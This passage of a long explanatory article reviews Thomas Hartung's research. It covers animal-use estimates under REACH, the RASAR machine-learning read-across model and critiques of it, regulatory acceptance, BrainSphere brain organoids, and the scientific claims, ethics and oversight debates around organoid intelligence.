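
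Hartung and Rovida later helped to count the animals. In *4.2 million and counting…*, Knight, Hartung and Rovida (2023) found that companies had used about 2.9 million animals by December 2022 in tests of reproductive, developmental and repeated-dose toxicity. Tests that regulators had required but laboratories had not finished would use another 1.3 million. In a companion paper, *REACH out-numbered!*, Rovida, Busquet and colleagues (2023) estimated that all other kinds of test had used between 0.6 and 3.2 million, and thought the lower end more likely.

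These figures total 4.8 to 7.4 million, which is below ECHA's estimate and far below the 54 million forecast in 2009. Changes made to REACH in 2022 could add 3.6 to 7.0 million more. Even the highest total, 14.4 million, would be about a quarter of the 2009 forecast. Knight and her co-authors correctly stressed that their count exceeded the Commission's original figure of 2.6 million, but ECHA was already using the higher estimate in 2009.

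The Commission's statistics also support this. Its roadmap reports just over 15 million uses of animals in regulatory tests in the EU between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them (about 6 million) for chemical safety. The 6 million figure includes tests on pesticides and many medicines as well as those for REACH, but excludes tests done outside the EU.

Hartung has a partial defence, because the forecast assumed that companies would comply fully and many did not. Gilbert (2011) reported in *Nature* that companies had left gaps in their safety data and that regulators had done little to make them fill the gaps. When ECHA does check registrations, it rejects 75% of the read-across arguments, according to Rovida and colleagues, and may then ask for animal tests. Animal use therefore fell below the forecast partly because companies avoided or postponed tests.

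But the forecast also included far too many chemicals. In 2018 Hartung and his colleagues defended it by noting that ECHA expected about 60,000 registrations that year, close to their figure of 56,202. ECHA was counting dossiers, however, and several companies can file dossiers for the same substance. ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* (2023) covered 12,439 registered substances across all the deadlines. Hartung was right that the Commission's first estimate was too low, but ECHA's criticism of his forecast has proved much more accurate than the forecast itself.

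### A computer that reads across

REACH also gave Hartung a large supply of data. Companies must submit the studies they hold, and ECHA publishes summaries online, but not in a form that computers can easily analyse. In December 2014, Hartung's group downloaded the summaries and used software to extract the results of about 800,000 studies on about 10,000 chemicals.

The database showed how often laboratories had repeated the same experiment. They had tested two chemicals in rabbits' eyes more than 90 times each, and another 67 chemicals more than 45 times each. This happened partly because countries used to insist on their own data, and partly because competing companies did not know about each other's tests. The wasteful repetition made it possible to check how often a second animal test agreed when the first had found a chemical hazardous.

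Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018), with Hartung as senior author, answered this question for six common hazards in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR)*, then built a computer model to predict the same hazards. In ordinary read-across, an expert picks one or a few similar chemicals and argues case by case that their results apply to the chemical being assessed. The group wanted to automate this method so that anyone could measure how often its predictions were right.

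The computer describes each chemical by 881 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a certain kind of ring. It then measures how similar two chemicals are by dividing the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has. If two chemicals have 100 features each and share 80, they have 120 different features between them, so their similarity is 80/120, or 67%.

The simple version of the model finds the hazardous chemical and the harmless chemical most similar to a new one, and uses those two similarities to calculate the probability that the new chemical is hazardous. When the probability falls in a middle range, the model makes no prediction. For skin allergy, that range was 43% to 50%, and the model classified 85% of chemicals. It correctly identified 80% of the hazardous ones but only half of the harmless ones.

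The more elaborate version, called data fusion, also uses information about other hazards. If nobody has tested a chemical's neighbours for eye irritation, for example, it helps to know whether they damage skin. The computer considers 74 properties. For each, it records what is known about the chemical itself, its similarity to the nearest chemical that has the property, and its similarity to the nearest one that lacks it. This makes 222 numbers per chemical. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then learns which of these numbers predict each hazard. The team had to exclude the hazard being predicted from these numbers, along with any property that would reveal it.

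To test the model, they split the chemicals into five groups, trained it on four and used it to predict the fifth, then repeated this so that each group was predicted once. Hartung reports an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 87% for the model and 81% for repeated animal tests. The table breaks the results down by hazard.

| Hazard | Repeated animal test: sensitivity / specificity | Data fusion model: sensitivity / specificity |
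|---|---|---|
| Acute poisoning by mouth | 87% / 97% | 94% / 86% |
| Acute poisoning through the skin | 65% / 91% | 89% / 94% |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 68% / 83% | 98% / 75% |
| Eye irritation | 75% / 92% | 99% / 70% |
| Skin allergy, guinea pig test | 70% / 95% | 80% / 96% |
| Skin allergy, mouse test | 82% / 89% | 80% / 96% |
| Genetic damage, two animal tests | 51% / 97% and 50% / 100% | 76% / 92% |

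On average, the model identified 89% of the hazardous chemicals, while a second animal test confirmed only 69%. But it correctly cleared only about 86% of the harmless chemicals, compared with 93% for the animal tests, so it raised roughly twice as many false alarms. A regulator may well accept more false alarms, since missing a poison is usually worse than restricting something harmless. The animal figures for genetic damage are uncertain because only eight of the retested chemicals were positive, but leaving that hazard out hardly changes the overall gap.

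### What the comparison leaves open

The two percentages measure different things, although news reports said that software had beaten animal tests. The animal figure is how often one experiment agrees with another on the same chemical, while the model's figure is how often it agrees with the chemical's official hazard classification, which experts may have based on several studies. Luechtefeld and colleagues acknowledge that such a classification can be more reliable than a single animal test. It is therefore easier to match consistently.

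Some of those classifications also came from read-across or other computer models. In those cases, the model may be reproducing an expert's earlier reasoning from similar chemicals, which is little evidence of whether the chemical is dangerous. Where the classifications came from animal tests, the model's agreement with them is no better evidence of effects on people than EPISKIN's agreement with rabbit tests was.

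The model does best with chemicals that toxicologists have already studied, because it uses whatever is known about a chemical's other hazards. A newly invented substance has no such record. The team also calculated the similarities once, using all the chemicals, before dividing them into groups for testing, so information from the test chemicals could have affected the training. This tends to make a model look better than it is. A trial on chemicals that were never in the database would show how much this matters. In 2018 the group said a formal validation with ICCVAM, the US committee that had reviewed the pyrogen tests, was under way.

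Vinicius Alves and colleagues criticised the paper in a comment in the same journal. Luechtefeld, Marsh and Hartung replied that the critics had missed the difference between their method and traditional models based on chemical structure. Outsiders could not easily rerun the analysis to settle the argument, because ECHA does not allow anyone to republish its data. The Food Packaging Forum noted that the group could share the database only with collaborators. It also quoted Mike Rasenberg, then ECHA's head of computational assessment, who called the work "a good initiative" but said that "we can't yet do all toxicology with a computer".

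The authors also had financial interests in the model. One worked for Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety certification company that sold software based on it. The others, including Hartung, consulted for UL and received a share of the sales, and Luechtefeld and Marsh had founded a company, ToxTrack, to develop such tools. They disclosed these interests in the paper, as Hartung had eventually done with his blood test for pyrogens. Disclosure is less reassuring here, though, because other laboratories had run trials of the pyrogen test, while the model had only been cross-validated by its own developers.

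The group calculated that the model could have saved 2.8 million animals under REACH after 2013, but called this "very theoretical". The figure relies on the 2009 forecast, which was too high, and the model did not cover reproductive toxicity, the testing of which uses a large share of the animals under REACH. The paper does establish that common animal tests often fail to reproduce their own positive results, and that a computer can predict many existing classifications cheaply. Such predictions are already useful for deciding which of thousands of untested chemicals to examine first, or for dropping a suspect ingredient before a company has invested in it.

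### What regulators accept

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the model's developers report that Australia went furthest by including the method in its new chemicals legislation. Regulators elsewhere accept read-across in principle but judge each case separately. The OECD warned in 2023 that even a valid computer model can produce predictions that are unacceptable for some regulatory purposes.

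Hartung and Rovida (2025), in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age*, compare the rules of two EU agencies. ECHA's assessors use a checklist that covers six types of read-across argument. They check whether the chemicals are similar enough in structure and whether the body handles them in the same way. If the company has not justified a key point, ECHA often asks for more data, which can mean an animal test. The European Food Safety Authority issued guidance in 2025 that sets out seven steps for making the argument, including an explicit assessment of uncertainty. The authority tells companies to try cell tests and computer models before they consider new animal experiments. Both agencies require the company to explain why the prediction holds for its particular chemical, even if the method has a high average accuracy. This is a problem for the data fusion model, whose developers concede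 that adding more data made its predictions harder to explain.

In June 2026, ECHA reported on the registrations it had received up to July 2025. Companies used read-across for 24.4% of the information required, but computer models that predict hazards from chemical structure for only 2.7%, according to a summary by CIRS, a regulatory consultancy. The quality of the read-across arguments varied widely, and many fell short of the legal requirements.

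Cell tests have done better where the biology is simpler. They made up 89.4% of new studies of skin irritation and corrosion between 2022 and 2025. This change began with the artificial skin that ECVAM endorsed under Hartung. The Commission's 2026 roadmap gives artificial intelligence an important role in replacing the remaining animal tests, provided the new methods protect people and the environment equally well. According to the roadmap, no single method will be enough for reproductive toxicity and the effects of repeated doses, and regulators will have to combine results from several methods and change how they judge safety.

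## From BrainSphere organoids to organoid intelligence

Harm to the developing brain is especially hard to test for. Early exposure to lead or methylmercury is linked to a lower IQ, but the effect may appear only years later, when a child struggles at school. Toxicologists still look for such harm mainly in animals, for instance by testing how well rats learn to find a platform hidden in a pool of water. But human brains develop differently from those of rats, particularly in the hippocampus and other regions that support higher thought. *Organoid intelligence for developmental neurotoxicity testing* explains that the brain is vulnerable while stem cells multiply, while young neurons migrate, and while they form connections and lose surplus ones. A flat culture of one cell type can reproduce only some of these processes. Hartung's laboratory wanted human tissue that contained several kinds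 of brain cell and could be made in large, uniform batches.

A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional culture of brain cells that reproduces some features of the developing brain. To make one, scientists take adult cells, usually from skin, and reprogram them into stem cells that can become almost any cell type. They then use growth factors to turn these into brain cells. Researchers first described brain organoids made from reprogrammed cells in 2013. In large early organoids, the cells in the middle died for lack of oxygen, and the organoids also varied in size and composition. This variation is a serious problem for toxicologists, who need to know that a difference between two organoids is due to the chemical they are testing.

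Pamies, Barrera and colleagues (2016), in *A Human Brain Microphysiological System Derived from Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells*, solved much of this by shaking the cells. They put two million immature neural cells in each well of a six-well plate and kept the plate turning at 88 revolutions a minute for up to eight weeks. The cells clumped together, and the movement kept the clumps round and separate. From day 17 the spheres measured about 0.31 mm across, small enough for oxygen to reach the centre. Each plate produced about 500 spheres.

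After eight weeks, about 70% of the cells were neurons, of several chemical types. Another 19% were astrocytes, which support and protect neurons. Oligodendrocytes, which wrap the long fibres of neurons in a fatty insulation called myelin, made up between 3% and 11%, depending on the marker used to count them. Few earlier cultures had shown human cells wrapping fibres in myelin. Myelin covered 4% of the fibres at two weeks, 25% at four and 42% at eight, and electron microscope images confirmed the wrapping.

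The electrical evidence was weaker. The team placed organoids on plates fitted with electrodes and analysed 25 electrodes that had picked up activity. In any one recording, only 20–40% of these reached the threshold of one spike every 20 seconds, and Pamies and colleagues wrote that the method needed more work. The evidence of reproducibility was better, since the mix of cells was similar in at least three independent experiments. But those experiments used one cell line, and other lines behaved differently and needed a different shaking speed. This was an early step in validation, with one laboratory repeating its own method.

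The laboratory later called the organoids BrainSpheres. In 2021 Chesnut, Hartung and others used them to study chemicals that disrupt myelin, and the group has since engineered a version with glowing oligodendrocytes, which are easier to count after an exposure. With NIH and FDA funding, it is also testing mixtures of toxic substances. Johns Hopkins patented the production method, with Hartung as a named inventor, and licensed it to AxoSim, a New Orleans company. He receives a share of the royalties and consults for the company.

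### The workshop and the declaration

The idea of computing with organoids grew out of testing whether chemicals impair learning. Such tests need tissue that can learn, and tissue that can learn might also compute. At an online Johns Hopkins workshop on 22–24 February 2022, Hartung's colleague Lena Smirnova, who co-wrote the BrainSphere paper, traced the idea back to the BrainSphere model.

*First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hartung opened with two precedents. In 2001 Steve Potter's group at Georgia Tech used cultured rat brain cells to control a robot. More recently Cortical Labs, an Australian company, trained a flat layer of neurons to play the video game Pong. Hartung wanted to do similar work with three-dimensional human tissue, which resembles a brain more closely, and asked whether researchers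 could grow "the next supercomputer" in a lab.

Two publications followed on 28 February 2023. One of them, *Organoid intelligence (OI)* (Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues, 2023), set out the scientific programme, coined the term organoid intelligence and proposed linking the organoids to electronics. Its authors included the biostatistician Brian Caffo, the engineer David Gracias, who developed electrodes that wrap around an organoid, and Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs.

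The other was a manifesto by 43 workshop participants, *The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence* (2023), which Hartung, Smirnova and Itzy Morales Pantoja drafted. They called the potential benefits "world-changing" and the challenges "daunting", and urged scientists to guard against any form of consciousness in organoids. In early 2024 Hartung reported that organoid intelligence had entered the US government's goals for biotechnology and that the National Science Foundation was planning a programme on it.

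Frontiers, which published both texts, had helped to pay for the workshop. Its chief executive editor told participants how it would promote the article, including with a version for children. Hartung was already chief editor of another Frontiers journal, which published the workshop report. The publisher had therefore helped to launch the field it was publishing on, though this does not make the science wrong.

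### The proposed computer

Much of what Smirnova and colleagues described did not yet exist. The table separates what they or others had achieved by 2023 from what they proposed.

| Part | Achieved by 2023 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Organoid | Under 0.5 mm wide, fewer than 100,000 cells | About 10 million cells |
| Nutrient supply | Nutrients seep in from outside, to a depth of about 0.3 mm | Tiny channels that deliver oxygen and nutrients and remove waste |
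| Electrodes | A soft shell that recorded from an organoid through three channels | Many more channels, and possibly probes inside the organoid |
| Stimulation and feedback | Organoids reacted to electrical pulses; flat cultures played Pong | Organoids trained by feedback, then connected to sensors, retinal organoids and one another |
| Machine learning | Methods from brain imaging and related fields | Software that works out how an input changes the organoid and its output |

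Feedback is crucial. In the Pong experiment, a computer converted the ball's position into electrical signals, read the neurons' response as a movement of the paddle, and then stimulated the neurons again based on the result. This is called a closed loop. In an open loop, researchers stimulate the cells and record their response, but the response doesn't affect what stimulation the cells receive next.

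Software trains an artificial neural network by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting that connection directly. Nobody can do that with the connections in living tissue, so Smirnova and colleagues thought reinforcement learning, in which a system receives feedback on its performance and adjusts itself, was a more promising model for training organoids.

Their case for organoid intelligence rests on the efficiency of the human brain. In 2022 the world's fastest supercomputer, Frontier, performed about 1.1 billion billion calculations a second and used 21 megawatts. By one estimate the brain works at a similar speed on 20 watts, about a million times less power. The brain also seems to need far fewer examples to learn. People need about ten examples to learn to judge whether two shapes are the same, whereas in a 2018 study a machine had not learned to do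 this after ten million. The Go program AlphaGo trained on 160,000 games, which would take a person playing five hours a day more than 175 years.

These figures describe whole human brains, and an organoid is about three million times smaller than one. A person who learns a task from ten examples has had years of practice at seeing, while an organoid has no senses and no past experience. The organoid also needs an incubator, pumps, electronics and, according to the authors, supercomputers to analyse its signals. They conceded that modern cell culture has a large energy footprint and that the comparisons were "only" illustrations. The machine results are also old, and AI has improved enormously since.

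Nobody seems to have settled the question by measuring a complete system. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, calls today's biocomputers more efficient than any supercomputer, but admits that exact measures are scarce and supports the claim with a figure for a brain. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, a review from Tianjin University, also say that living networks use very little energy, but describe the technology as embryonic.

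Hartung has become more cautious. He told Spichak that a biocomputer that learns might need several years of training, as people do, and that this would limit its uses. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of learning from little data. He now thinks the research could help engineers design electronic hardware that works more like a brain. The founders of the companies selling access to living neurons are more optimistic. Fred Jordan of the Swiss firm FinalSpark expects biocomputers to be far more useful in ten years than quantum computers are today.

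### The building blocks of learning

The group's main experimental result so far is in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks* (Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues, 2025). Smirnova led the work, and Hartung and three Cortical Labs researchers were among the co-authors. The team asked whether the organoids had the cellular machinery that brains use to learn.

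The team grew organoids for up to 14 weeks. They measured the activity of genes involved in learning, filmed the calcium signals that accompany neurons firing, and recorded electrical activity on dense electrode arrays. At weeks 8 and 13 they added drugs that act on the main chemical signals between neurons. At week 14 they applied theta-burst stimulation, a pattern of rapid electrical pulses that physiologists use to change the strength of neural connections.

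The organoids made the receptors that neurons need to strengthen or weaken their connections, and several genes that brains switch on when forming memories became more active as the organoids matured. Rhythmic calcium signals appeared at week 4. By week 8 the neurons were firing less often but more synchronously, which suggests a better-connected network. The network also showed signs of criticality, a state in which activity neither dies out nor spreads uncontrollably and which theorists associate with efficient information processing. After theta-burst stimulation, some connections became stronger and others weaker, both briefly and over a longer period.

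However, fewer of the organoids were active between weeks 10 and 14, and their calcium signals were weaker. Genes for signalling between neurons were also less active at 12 to 13 weeks than at eight, perhaps because astrocytes made up more of the tissue. This decline matters because larger and longer-lived organoids are central to the plan to use them for computing.

Changing the strength of a connection is a mechanism of learning and can reasonably be called a building block. But the stimulation involved no task at which the organoids could do better or worse. To show that an organoid had learned a task, researchers would have to score its performance, show that feedback caused it to improve, and test whether the improvement lasted.

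Other laboratories have come closer. *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks*, from Neuroscience News, describes a closed-loop experiment in which organoids controlled a virtual cart with a pole balanced on it. Their electrical spikes moved the cart, and pulses conveyed the pole's angle to them. When they failed to improve, a computer program selected which neurons to stimulate as training. The success rate was 46% with this training and 4.5% with random training. This is good evidence that feedback improved the organoids' performance, though the software had to determine how to train them. Another group used an organoid as a "reservoir", which transforms a signal that ordinary software then learns to interpret, so much of the learning takes place in the software.

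Hartung's group has also brought organoid intelligence back to toxicology. A chemical that stops an organoid's connections from strengthening may impair learning in people, and testing for this doesn't require the organoid to compute anything useful. The only accepted cell test of how chemicals affect neural network function still uses rat neurons, and nobody has yet used it to measure changes in connection strength. *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids* (Mohapatra, Alam El Din et al., 2026), a review co-authored by Hartung and Smirnova, proposes adding organoid tests to the existing set of cell tests for harm to brain development. It suggests starting with metals such as lead, whose effects on children are well known.

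No organoid measurement has yet been validated for judging whether a chemical harms brain function. Most organoids resemble a fetal or newborn brain, so they are poorly suited to studying dementia. Laboratories grow organoids with different recipes and interpret the recordings with different software. Electrode arrays can stimulate the tissue and record its response but handle few samples at a time, while calcium imaging is faster but poor at delivering patterned electrical pulses. It also remains difficult to calculate what dose in a dish corresponds to a child's exposure.

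### Ethicists in the laboratory

Hartung made ethics part of the project from the start. In this approach, known as embedded ethics, ethicists work alongside the research team and raise problems as they come up. Jeffrey Kahn, Debra Mathews and Lomax Boyd of the Johns Hopkins Berman Institute of Bioethics spoke at the 2022 workshop. Mathews presented interviews with 60 patients, who broadly supported organoid research but wanted limits on work with brain organoids. An ethicist now attends all of Hartung's laboratory meetings.

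An embedded ethicist can object before an experiment begins, which is more useful than a review afterwards. But embedded ethicists are also the researchers' colleagues. Kahn co-wrote the 2023 article and Boyd signed the declaration, so both had publicly supported the field they were helping to assess. Smirnova and colleagues also admitted that embedded ethics has no built-in way to find out what the public thinks, and proposed regular exchanges between researchers, ethicists and members of the public.

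In *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence from ethical, legal, and social points of view*, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova (2024) wrote that organoids "clearly" lack consciousness at present. Scientists do not agree on what produces consciousness, but most theories require information to be integrated across the whole brain. An organoid lacks that organisation and has far fewer neurons than the 86 billion in a human brain. Hartung and his co-authors expected the question to return as engineers make organoids more complex.

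They argued that an organoid's moral status depends on what the tissue can do, above all whether it can feel. Human neurons alone do not give it a claim to protection, however many there are. They also thought it relevant that scientists make organoids deliberately, for the benefit of patients. This argument is weaker, because people also breed farm animals deliberately, and that does not settle whether the animals can suffer.

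Donor consent is a more immediate problem. Someone who gave skin cells for medical research may not want them used in a computer, and the scientists may never have met the donor. Pamies and colleagues, for example, ordered their cells from a cell bank. Hartung and colleagues want consent forms to state how the cells are likely to be used, who will own the results and how donors can withdraw. They also suggest online systems that would let donors change their permissions as new uses appear.

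### The word "intelligence" and the case for oversight

Some of the doubts about the name came from workshop participants. Members of the ethics group warned that "intelligence" makes people think of sentience and consciousness. Those discussing organoids asked whether predicting a response would count as "intelligence or just adaptability". Smirnova and colleagues replied in part that they had chosen the term to present the field as a complement to artificial intelligence. They acknowledged that words for human abilities "cannot be directly translated" to cell cultures.

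Their glossary defines sentience in an organoid as basic responsiveness to a stimulus such as light or heat, a definition that a thermostat would also meet. Few readers of a news story will know that scientists use the word this way. In 2024 Hartung set a much higher standard for intelligence, arguing that true cognition probably requires an internal model of cause and effect. Neither his group's experiments nor the balancing of a virtual pole comes close to demonstrating such a model. "Organoid learning" would have been a more accurate name for the research, although even that would have been premature in 2023.

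Hype was also a concern when more than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists met at Asilomar in California on 10–12 November 2025. Sergiu Pasca, a neuroscientist who works with organoids, and Henry Greely, a legal scholar at Stanford, called the meeting. According to Stanford's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, they and 15 co-authors had argued in *Science* that the field needed a permanent international process to monitor and guide it. Assembloids are organoids of different brain regions joined together. The conference report, Stanford's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), has a section on sensationalism and another on why existing mechanisms are insufficient.

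Greely explained in The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* that there is a gap in oversight because one kind of committee reviews research on people and another reviews research on animals, but an organoid is neither. He had also identified a dilemma that Smirnova and colleagues named after him. Scientists use organoids partly because they cannot ethically experiment on living human brains, but the more closely an organoid resembles a brain, the more the same objections apply to it. This dilemma is particularly serious for organoid intelligence because it aims to make organoids larger, better connected and able to learn.

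In May 2026 Hartung told Spichak that the experiments were still "so far away" from anything relevant to ethicists. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with having an ethicist at every meeting, but even some people who want more oversight support it as a judgement about today's organoids. According to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation*, the Asilomar meeting made no decisions, and researchers there agreed that organoids were still too simple to need immediate action.

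The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to prepare in advance, and Hartung's written position is closer to Greely's than his remark suggests. In 2024 he and his co-authors wrote that ordinary ethics committees lack the expertise to judge every organoid experiment. They called for international agreement on donor consent and on restrictions for complex organoids, and suggested that the World Health Organization could lead this. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026), published in the same month as his remark, went further by recommending, as the first of nine recommendations, that the government examine how future laws could regulate emerging biotechnologies.
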